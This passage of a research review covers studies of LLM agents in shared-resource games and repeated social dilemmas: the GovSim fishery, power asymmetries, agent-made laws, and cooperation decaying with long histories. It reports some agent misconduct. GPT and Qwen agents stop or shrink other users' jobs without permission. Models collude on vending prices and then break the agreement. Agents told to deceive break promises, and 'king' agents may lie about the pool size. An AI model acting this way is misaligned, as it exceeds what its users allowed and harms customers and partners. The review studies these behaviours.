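2. The software announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
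3. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons.

A run lasts at most 12 months and ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons. The rules in the prompt tell each agent to maximise its income over many months but don't specify how many.

The sustainability threshold is the most the group can take without shrinking next month's stock. Because the remaining fish double, the threshold is half the current stock, or 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. The table shows what happens if all five agents catch the same amount every month.

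| Catch per agent | Stock at the start of each month | Lake lasts | Each agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 throughout | 12 months | 84 |
| 10 | 100 throughout | 12 months | 120 |
| 11 | 100, 90, 70, 30 | Gone in month 4 | 39 |
| 12 | 100, 80, 40 | Gone in month 3 | 32 |
| 20 | 100 | Gone in month 1 | 20 |

If each agent catches 12 tons a month, the agents leave 40 tons in the first month, which grow to 80, and 20 tons in the second, which grow to 40. In the third month each agent can catch only 8 tons, and nothing remains to reproduce. Each agent's total catch is 88 tons smaller than if they had all caught 10 tons a month.

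The threshold falls with the stock, so agents can't repair the damage by going back to 10 tons. After one month at 12 tons each, the lake starts the next month with 80 tons and can sustain only 8 tons per agent. If the agents return to 10, the lake still runs out in the fourth month. If they drop to 6 for one month, it refills completely, and each agent has caught only 2 tons less over the two months than if it had stayed at 10.

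A purely selfish agent has good reason to hold back if it expects the others to do the same. While the other four take 10 tons each, it could take the remaining 60 tons at once, but it would never catch anything again. Taking 10 tons a month earns more if the game lasts longer than six months. If the agent expects the others to empty the lake, however, it has no reason to hold back, because they would take whatever it left. Everyone taking as much as possible is therefore also an equilibrium. The agents make their first catch before they have talked, so a collapse in the first month could come from short-sightedness or from a pessimistic belief about the others.

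### The results from 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in the fishery and five times in each of two other versions. In one, shepherds decide how many flocks to send to a shared pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how much to produce, and each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of a shared river. The resource follows the same rules in all three versions, so the sustainable limits are the same.

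Seven of the 16 models, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, and four more lasted less than two months on average. The table shows how often the other five lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
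| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

GPT-4-turbo sustained the lake in all five runs and the pasture in none of five. Five runs give only a rough estimate of each success rate, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river are harder because the agent has to track two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

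Agents could also survive all 12 months while making poor use of the resource, for example by never fishing. In the fishery, GPT-4o's agents caught only 71 tons each out of a possible 120, while GPT-4-turbo's caught 109.

In another test, a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after they had spent three months together with the chance to settle on a sustainable catch. It was prompted to want money and not care whether any fish remained. The average survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. The whole drop came from the pasture and the river, where the resource ran out soon after the newcomer arrived and no group survived. Every fishery group survived, including one in which the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after the others discussed it with the group. The test doesn't isolate the newcomer's effect, because the four original agents' prompts also had a new line about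 caring for their village.

Piatti and colleagues also removed the monthly discussion for the four models with the best survival rates. Overuse, measured as the share of catches above the sustainable amount, rose by about 22 percentage points. Survival time fell by only about a month, which could be chance. The effect varied a lot between models. With GPT-4o agents, the river lasted 9.2 months with discussion and 2.4 without. But without discussion, Qwen-110B agents overused the resource slightly less often in two versions and much less often in the pasture.

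When the agents did talk, they usually agreed on a limit at or below the threshold. GPT-4-turbo classed 54% of their remarks as negotiation and 45% as sharing information. Only 1% excused or punished someone's behaviour, so the agents rarely enforced their agreements in words.

### Did the agents fail to look ahead?

Piatti and colleagues propose that most models failed because they couldn't simulate the long-term effects of greedy actions on the group. To test this, they gave the models four sets of 150 questions and compared the scores with survival times in the game. The table gives the fit as R², the share of the variation in survival time that a straight-line fit to the scores explains. The last column gives Llama-3-70B's results on the fishery questions.

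| What the question asks | Fit with survival time (R²) | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Predict next month's stock if everyone catches a given amount | 0.69 | 16% |
| Choose how much to catch this month | 0.92 | 4% |
| Find the largest sustainable catch per agent, assuming equal catches | 0.76 | 100% |
| Find the same number without being told that catches are equal | 0.82 | 76% |

These high fits are weaker evidence than they look. The best-fitting question is almost word for word the one that agents answer in the game, so its score mainly measures whether a model makes the same choice twice. The other fits could reflect general ability. Stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so an unrelated set of mathematics problems might have predicted survival too.

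Piatti and colleagues describe the last question as a test of beliefs about others. It is an odd test of that, because the prompt contains no information about the other agents. A model gets the answer right by assuming that everyone will catch the same amount.

Some models exhaust the resource even though they can work out the sustainable limit. Llama-3-70B calculated the sustainable catch perfectly when asked, yet it emptied the lake in the first month of every run. In the pollution version, Claude 3 Opus found the limit in at least 99% of questions but exhausted the river in the first month of all five runs. Both models seem to work out the limit only when asked. Llama's understanding was incomplete, though, since it was usually wrong about next month's stock.

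### Asking what happens if everyone does it

Piatti and colleagues then tried to make the consequences more obvious. They used universalization, an idea from moral philosophy in which you judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Before each catch, they added a sentence to the agent's memory saying that if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake's population will shrink next month, with F set to the current sustainable amount.

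The sentence added about four months to the average survival time and raised each agent's average catch by 29 tons over a run. It prompts the agent to think about everyone, but it also gives the agent the answer to the calculation, so these gains are weaker evidence for the foresight explanation than is often assumed.

Which part matters probably depends on the model:

- **Llama-3-70B** went from one month to 12 in the fishery and the pollution version, though it still failed in the pasture. It could already calculate the limit, so the sentence probably worked mostly as a reminder to use it.
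- **Claude 3 Haiku** also went from one month to 12 in the fishery. It had found the limit in only 9% of the questions, so it probably needed the number.
- **GPT-4o** already survived every fishery run, but its catch rose from 71 tons to 117. It had been fishing too little, and the number told it how much more it could take.

Researchers could test the two parts separately by giving some agents only the limit and asking others only what would happen if everyone did the same.

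### The same game in different words

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per model. All eight of the original models they tested survived or failed as before. Of the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the lake in every run and caught almost the maximum. GPT-4o-mini's agents each took 20 tons in the first month and emptied the lake. With the universalization sentence, they survived all 12 months and caught the full 120 tons each.

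Curvo and colleagues also tested a version in which agents share a house and must spend effort removing trash before it makes the house unlivable. They describe this as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Eight of 11 models survived every run, compared with three of the same 11 in the fishery. They suggest the difference comes from loss aversion, a tendency to try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. A simpler explanation may be that many models split the total equally among the five agents, which destroys the fishery when they split all the fish but does no such harm when they split the cleaning.

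Other fishery runs mixed models. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived every run, while groups with three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents survived one run in three. Groups with a GPT-4o-mini majority collapsed almost immediately. When the fish stock lasted long enough for the agents to hold a discussion, GPT-4o-mini usually cut its catch afterwards.

Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent did surprisingly badly, lasting 3.7 months on average. The falling threshold may explain this. In one conversation from a DeepSeek group, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had taken 20 tons agreed to a limit of 10 tons each from then on. If the other four had taken 10 tons each, the lake would have started the next month with 80 tons, which is not enough to sustain that limit. The DeepSeek agents avoided this by fishing less than usual when the stock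 was low.

Describing how the agents feel about each other can change the outcome. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements about the agents' attitudes, trust or influence to the prompts of four models, including GPT-4.1. In groups of three, entirely positive statements produced clearly better scores than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and statement type. The results were mixed when compared with no statement, and GPT-4.1 barely changed in groups of five. The statements didn't affect how the fish reproduce or what a catch is worth, so better arithmetic can't explain the difference. An agent may expect more restraint from others it has been told to like.

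### When one agent can take everything

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested whether models still conserve a shared resource when one agent has more power than the rest. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120, and whatever they left doubled each round, up to $120. The copies couldn't talk to each other, but they knew how many of the 12 rounds remained.

In the equal version, all four agents choose at once and can take up to $30 each. In the boss version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the king version, one agent also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and can lie about it. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds in five runs per condition.

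| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A king gains very little by taking everything early. Each agent earns a third of a point for every dollar it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king takes all of it, it earns 25 points and the game ends. If the king takes $15, it earns 20 points this round, and the remaining $60 grows back to $120. If everyone repeats this for 12 rounds, the king earns 240 points.

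A selfish king who looks ahead would therefore wait until the last round to take everything. In the surviving runs Borah shows, the GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly this, taking little early on and a large share at the end. The GPT-4o-mini kings took 96% of what the others had left and ended the game in the first round.

When asked, all six models chose the sustainable strategy over an immediate grab in 92% to 96% of test questions. In another test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount on every question. Borah concludes that the dominant agent's behaviour causes the collapses, not failures of reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, at least, seems able to compare the two plans, but it may not have done so while playing, or it may have been acting out the part of a king.

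Success in the equal version is weak evidence of foresight. GPT-4o-mini survived all of these runs, although it emptied GovSim's lake in the first month. In the equal version, an agent loses part of its own payoff as soon as it takes a dollar, so its net gain is only a twelfth of a point. Even an agent with little foresight therefore has little reason to overuse the pool.

### Agents that write their own rules

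Human communities often protect shared resources by making rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents in a GovSim fishery do the same by writing laws as short Python programs, which can cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. The software tests each law on a copy of the game and shows voters its immediate effects. Laws that win a majority then run automatically every month.

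This fishery also has a minimum catch. An agent that catches less than 7 tons in a month, and has no savings to cover the difference, leaves the game for good. When the lake is full, each agent should therefore catch between 7 and 10 tons.

The eight models were much newer than the original ones, and most did better even without laws. The lake lasted 12 months in 72.5% of runs, but the whole group avoided starvation in only 52.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 exhausted the lake in every run, usually by the third month. Mistral Large 3 never took more than the sustainable amount, but on average only 1.6 of its five agents survived to the end, even though the lake could have fed them all. GPT-5.4 Mini caught just the 7-ton minimum on average and kept everyone alive.

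The rate of survival without starvation was 75.0% when the agents could make laws, compared with 52.5% when they could not. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Rehm found that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56 tons, so it can sustain a catch of 28 tons a month, which feeds four agents but not five. No group avoided starvation without laws, and only one in 40 did with them. The agents often proposed laws to expel members, but across all versions of the game, only 1.6% of these passed when the preview named who would be expelled.

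Failure to understand the situation doesn't fully explain the voting. In a separate test, Rehm had voters consider two forms of the same expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when it would expel a named agent immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Two thirds of voters on the delayed form mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote. An agent that votes against its own expulsion may also be looking ahead well, since it gets nothing from a lake that survives without it.

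Letting the agents reason at length before proposing laws and making decisions raised the success rate in this version to 27.5%, and led them to propose and pass more expulsions. Giving them a shared reserve of 100 tons instead raised the rate to the same level. Five agents fall 7 tons short each month, so the reserve could cover the gap for 14 months, longer than the game lasts. With the reserve, 29 of 40 groups still failed, because the agents had to pass a law to distribute it and keep their catches low enough.

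### Shared budgets, calendars and servers

Fisheries are a convenient test, but people are more likely to give agents access to a shared computing budget or calendar. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied four such settings with models from 2026. They compared one agent that served all the users (a coordinator) with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The agents could message each other in only some of the teams.

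In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight token budget that is too small for all their jobs. In one example, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Each agent learns from its user how important that user's jobs are. The table shows the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result.

| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
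|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The coordinator and the team run on the same model, so a lack of ability can't explain the difference between them. Conflicting interests may explain some of it, because an agent can do its job properly by putting its own user first and still lower the total.

Other problems benefited none of the agents. Larger teams spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished, and many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. This inactivity is almost the opposite of GovSim's first-month collapses, in which every agent takes freely from the shared resource.

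Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. Teams with a leader and instructions to rank jobs by value even beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users.

GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group can score well even when its agents do things that the users would object to.

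Messages helped a great deal with the token budget but not in a clinic where agents competed for urgent appointments. There, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. These agents could already coordinate through shared patient notes and the calendar. The bigger problem was that they often offered patients a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams with messages from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

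A message also has to reach an agent before it acts. In a setting where personal assistants placed a joint order or booking, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but had the message in view in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

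Agents can also waste a resource by all making the same sensible choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents sent jobs to two servers. Server A had just recovered from a failure and could process six jobs a round, and server B could process two. With nine jobs and one round left, the researchers showed every agent a record of a successful job on A.

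When the prompt also explained that A would keep working once it had recovered, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A in each of 24 trials. In each trial, six jobs succeeded and three failed. If two agents had chosen B, eight jobs would have succeeded. Any single agent would also have done better by switching to B, where its job was certain to succeed, because its chance on A was only two in three.

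All five models left some capacity unused after seeing the record. The agents had correct evidence about the server, but they also needed to predict what the others would do with the same evidence. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite groups completed more jobs when every agent had a unique number than when they all had the same one. The agents chose each server about as often overall, but they no longer all chose the same one at once.

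## Cooperation that decays over hundreds of rounds

Most game experiments with LLM agents last at most a few dozen rounds, which may be too short to reveal a slow loss of cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues ran four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. Their agents often cooperated less when the prompt included more past rounds.

### How a single defection spreads

Suppose agents A and B play tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and A defects by mistake. In the next round, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. They then take turns defecting, which earns each an average of 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting.

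How far cooperation falls depends on how often the agents forgive. Let r be the chance that an agent cooperates after the other player cooperated, and f the chance that it cooperates after the other player defected. If both agents have the same r and f, and respond only to each other's last move, their cooperation rate eventually settles at:

f / (1 − r + f)

The table shows the cooperation rate for two agents that start by cooperating and have an r of 99%.

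| Chance of cooperating after a defection (f) | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 37% | 1% |
| 1% | 92% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 93% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

The second row is tit-for-tat with a 1% error rate. After ten rounds it is hard to distinguish from an agent that never forgives, and only a much longer game shows the difference. These cycles also need very little memory, since each agent looks back just one round.

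Language models produce similar cycles. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma-3-12B played for 30 rounds while the software reversed 10% of their moves. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to probe the other's strategy. The two then fell out of step, with one retaliating while the other tried to cooperate. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

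When agents told only to maximise their payoff could message each other, their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. The benefit depends on honesty, because agents told to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate.

### Cooperation and history length

Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with copies of one model playing each other. They ran every setting three times, with history lengths from 0 to 80 rounds and a continuation probability of 0.99. The four games were:

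- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Mutual cooperation earns 200 points each and mutual defection 100. A lone defector earns 300 and its partner nothing.
- **Public goods game.** Three agents each keep one point or contribute it to a pool, which the software multiplies by 1.5 and splits equally.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two agents each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gains 2 points and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
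- **Trust Game.** Mutual cooperation earns 10 points each and mutual defection 4. Player 1 can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperator, but player 2 earns only 6 by doing so.

With these payoffs, cooperating with grim trigger partners is best in every game when the continuation probability is above about 0.63, so the incentive to cooperate at 0.99 is very strong. The table shows how often agents cooperated when the history length was 2 and when it was 80.

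| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% → 20.6% | 43.5% → 5.2% | 42.0% → 2.7% | 28.7% → 3.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75.4% → 4.0% | 92.8% → 12.6% | 92.7% → 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% → 100% | 74.0% → 53.0% | 70.3% → 35.3% | 51.2% → 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9% → 85.3% | 74.9% → 50.3% | 25.2% → 16.6% | 37.8% → 34.8% |
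| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% → 100% | 82.6% → 45.8% | 99.2% → 100% | 45.0% → 2.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 100% | 99.8% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 50.8% → 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 88.9% → 8.0% | 98.0% → 98.3% |

Cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues class the other ten as immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or more, although Qwen dipped to 90.2% in the Trust Game at a length of 10. Whether a model is immune depends on the game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma but hardly at all in the other three games when it could see 80 rounds.

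Cooperation can fall sharply even when histories are short. GPT-OSS-20B's largest drop in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 84.9% to 36.2%, came between history lengths of 3 and 5. With no history, agents could neither reward cooperation nor punish defection, and they cooperated less than 15% of the time in nearly all the public goods and Trust Game settings.

Some of the averages combine very different runs. In the Traveler's Dilemma at a length of 40, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation averaged 34.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. This suggests that one group cooperated almost throughout and the other two almost never did. A few early moves may determine whether a group cooperates, and three runs are too few to estimate how often cooperation fails.

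The payoffs indicate that cooperation also faded within games. Liu and colleagues averaged each agent's payoff in two ways, once with all rounds weighted equally and once with early rounds weighted more heavily. For GPT-OSS-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two averages were nearly equal at a length of 2, at 189 and 193 points. At a length of 80 they were 114 and 134, so the agents earned more in the early rounds.

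### Whether the record causes the defection

Liu and colleagues propose that an occasional defection triggers retaliation, and both moves then stay in the prompt for many rounds. Seeing these moves makes further defection more likely, which adds more defections to the prompt. With a history length of 2, a defection drops out of the prompt after two rounds.

This explanation works only if the agents react to any defection in the record, however rare. An agent that responded to the share of defections would forgive a lapse more easily with a long memory, because a single defection makes up half of a two-round record but only 1/80 of an eighty-round one. If a partner defects at random in 2% of rounds, a two-round record contains a defection 4% of the time and an eighty-round record 80% of the time. An agent that is wary whenever it sees a defection would therefore be wary most of the time with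 the eighty-round record.

To separate the effect of a history's content from that of its length, the researchers gave agents an eighty-round Trust Game history in which only the most recent rounds were real. They replaced the older rounds with invented ones that showed mutual cooperation. The first column below comes from the ordinary games with a history length of 2.

| Model | 2 real rounds, nothing else | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real | 80 real |
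|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 97.4% | 31.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 87.9% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 84.0% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 45.4% | 28.5% | 34.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 36.3% | 13.5% | 3.4% |

This is the paper's most convincing experiment. The prompt was equally long in the last three columns, so length alone can't explain the collapse. The first two columns also show that a long history can help, because all five models cooperated more when 78 cooperative rounds preceded the same number of real ones.

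In the Traveler's Dilemma, the researchers also tried a second kind of invented history that mixed rounds of full cooperation with rounds of full defection. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a purely cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. Both Llama models almost always cooperated after either history.

An agent that sees 80 rounds of defection has good grounds to expect more, so these results don't prove that the agents reasoned badly about the record. The agent's mistake, as with the one stuck in mutual defection against tit-for-tat, is never testing whether the other player would cooperate again. With a history length of 2, Gemma switched to cooperation in round 3 of a Trust Game to disrupt a run of defections. With a history length of 80, it noted in round 256 that player 1 kept defecting and settled for 4 points a round. Player 2 loses only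 4 points by trying cooperation once, and would earn 6 more points in every later round if cooperation were restored.

### Agents with unequal memories

For all five models tested in the Trust Game, an agent that saw 80 rounds of history cooperated less than a partner in the same game that saw two. This is what we would expect if long memory itself makes agents less forgiving.

| Model | Agent that sees 2 rounds | Agent that sees 80 rounds |
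|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 32.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.2% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 30.5% |

However, player 1 had the short memory and player 2 had the long one, and the two roles have different payoffs. Swapping the memories would show how much of the gap comes from the roles. Player 1 has the greater temptation to defect, so the roles may well have made the gap smaller.

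Results are less uniform in the public goods game, where all players have the same role. In a group with one short-memory agent and two long-memory ones, GPT-OSS-20B's short-memory agent contributed 37.7% of the time and the long-memory agents 5.0%. For Llama-4-Scout, the difference was under one percentage point. Llama-4-Scout groups cooperated more when one or two of the three agents had a long memory (89% and 90%) than when none did (83%), although Liu and colleagues describe distrust as contagious. Cooperation was lower only when all three had a long memory (46%), and those runs varied widely.

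Playing against copies also leaves out the main benefit of a long memory, which is protection against exploiters. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) simulates the trade-off with agents that are not language models. After one violation in period 10, agents that remembered one period restored cooperation by period 13, and those that remembered five did so by period 17. Agents that remembered ten had not fully recovered by period 25, but their longer punishment was a better deterrent.

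### What the reasoning adds

Liu and colleagues also counted how often the models' reasoning used suspicious words, such as "betray", "risk" and "retaliate", and cooperative words, such as "trust", "mutual" and "long-term", as the history grew. Between history lengths 2 and 80, the rate of suspicious words changed by no more than 11% in any of five models. Cooperative words became rarer in all five, and in GPT-OSS-20B they fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand.

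The paper's "paranoia ratio", which is suspicious words as a share of all uses of words from the two lists, therefore rose. In GPT-OSS-20B it rose from 0.29 to 0.49, even though suspicious words became slightly less common. These counts fit the paper's claim that the agents lost cooperative intent rather than becoming more paranoid.

A third comparison, of foresight, used two lists of terms, one forward-looking and the other cautious or backward-looking. At a length of 80, forward-looking terms made up 50% of matched terms in the immune settings and 34% in the others. This difference is partly built into the lists. The forward-looking list includes "forgive", "mutual cooperat" and "maintain cooperat", which a model is likely to write whenever it has decided to cooperate, whatever its reason. The other list includes "pattern" and "consistently", but Llama-4-Scout used "consistently" to describe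 80 rounds of unbroken cooperation just before it cooperated again.

Removing the written reasoning tests its effect more directly. When the prompt asked only for a move, agents with a history length of 80 cooperated more in 17 of the 28 settings, less in four and equally in seven. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate in the Trust Game rose from 6.9% to 100%. Liu and colleagues highlight the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most, which makes the effect look more general than it is. In the public goods game, for example, removing reasoning lowered Gemma's contribution rate from 53.0% to zero.

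When Gemma answered without reasoning, its choices were nearly fixed within each game. At most history lengths, it cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and almost never in the public goods game. An agent that always cooperates, regardless of the history, will seem unharmed by a long memory, but it would also keep cooperating with a partner that always defects.

Both GPT-OSS models still cooperated much less with a long history when the prompt told them not to explain. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 96.8% to 25.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. OpenAI trained these models to reason before answering, so they may have reasoned despite the instruction. At a history length of 3, several models' results without reasoning suddenly resemble their results with it. Gemma's contributions, for example, jump from 0% at length 2 to 79.2% at length 3 and return to 0% at length 5. Those runs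 may have used the wrong prompt.

### Training on forward-looking reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested whether foresight protects cooperation by training Mistral-7B on reasoning from the public goods game. Llama-3.3-70B scored 12,000 pieces of reasoning for how forward-looking, coherent and specific they were, and further filters reduced these to 1,843. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on the remaining pieces using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

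| Game | Original, length 2 | Original, length 80 | Trained, length 2 | Trained, length 80 | Gain at length 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 96.9% | 85.3% | 100% | 100% | 14.7 points |
| Public goods | 74.9% | 50.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 49.6 points |
| Trust Game | 37.8% | 34.8% | 92.1% | 100% | 65.2 points |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 25.2% | 16.6% | 71.0% | 95.9% | 79.3 points |

Training produced large gains, but most of them can't come from undoing the effect of a long memory. In the Traveler's Dilemma, lengthening the history had lowered the original model's cooperation by only 8.6 points, while training raised it by 79.3. The trained model cooperated far more at every history length.

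The model may have learned to cooperate without learning to look ahead. The researchers selected the reasoning examples for their style, not for the move they led to, but 98% of the forward-looking ones ended in cooperation. The training data therefore included almost no cases in which thinking about the future led to defection.

Liu and colleagues answer that the training carried over to games it didn't include. In one of these, the Traveler's Dilemma, cooperation has the label A3, which rules out the crudest explanation, that Mistral learned to output the label A0. The Trust Game doesn't rule it out, because cooperation has the same label there as in training. Even in the Traveler's Dilemma the result was unstable, and at some history lengths 12% to 25% of runs collapsed into defection. Nor does the transfer show that Mistral learned foresight, since a general disposition to cooperate would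 carry over just as well.

The two explanations predict different behavior against a player that always defects and in a game that is unlikely to continue. An agent with foresight should defect in both cases, while one that has only learned to cooperate would still cooperate. Liu and colleagues report neither test. Their games also don't show whether the trained model can recover from a defection, because it played against a copy of itself and both always cooperated. A second control would be to train Mistral on cooperative reasoning that doesn't mention the future.

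*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that avoids part of this problem. The measure is an agent's cooperation with generous opponents minus its cooperation with extortionate ones, which exploit cooperation, so an agent that always cooperates scores zero. In 30-round games, a brief reminder to maximise total payoff made several small reasoning models cooperate more selectively. Liu and colleagues' prompt already contained such a reminder, so it isn't always enough.

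### Forgiveness in newer models

Akata and colleagues found GPT-4 unforgiving in 2023, and several frontier models from 2026 still rarely cooperate after a defection. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports the chance that each model cooperates, given its opponent's last move. The last column shows the result of the formula for two agents with the same r and f.

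| Model | After cooperation (r) | After defection (f) | Implied long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2% |

These implied rates are an illustration rather than a forecast, because the figures come mostly from ten-round games with a known end and pool many opponents, including some that always defect. Refusing to forgive opponents that always defect is correct. The known end also lowers cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 but never in round 10, which looks more like foresight than a loss of trust.

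The same experiments show how much the setting matters. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost always in Liu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, but in these experiments it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 22.2% of the time after a defection. Small changes in wording can have effects as large. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the description of GPT-5.2's role from prose to a bulleted list with the same meaning, and cooperation between two copies fell by 76 percentage points. Changing how the prompt presented the history usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points, but these games lasted only ten rounds.

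Frontier models adjust to the partner they face. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. This comparison doesn't test whether the models can restore cooperation after it has broken down.

Cooperation can last through long interactions. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write complete strategies, which software then played for 1,000 rounds. When strategies written to be cooperative played each other, they cooperated at least 99% of the time. A written strategy applies the same rule throughout the game, whereas an agent that rereads a growing record of past rounds can reason its way to a new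 one.

Mistakes remained a problem even for these strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar simulated populations in which successful players multiplied, starting with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players. Without errors, aggressive players took over in 2% of simulations for Claude's strategies and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When the software reversed 10% of moves, these figures rose to 24% and 31%.

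Newer models have also competed over a simulated year in Vending-Bench, a test from the safety company Andon Labs in which each model runs a vending machine. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol emailed Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to propose a minimum price and soon sold below it. The models failed to cooperate, but their customers would have paid more if the agreement had held.

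## Proposed causes and the interventions that test them

An agent's moves alone rarely show why it failed, but each of the five explanations below predicts that different interventions will help.

| Proposed cause | Should help | Should not help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never makes the inference | Giving it the correct belief, or training it to update beliefs | Calculating the best response to its own belief |
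| It makes the inference, but the result doesn't reach its action | Calculating the best response to its own belief | Giving it more evidence |
| It continues the pattern of moves in its prompt | Making a move appear less often in the record, even if the record implies the same thing | Showing more clearly what each move earns |
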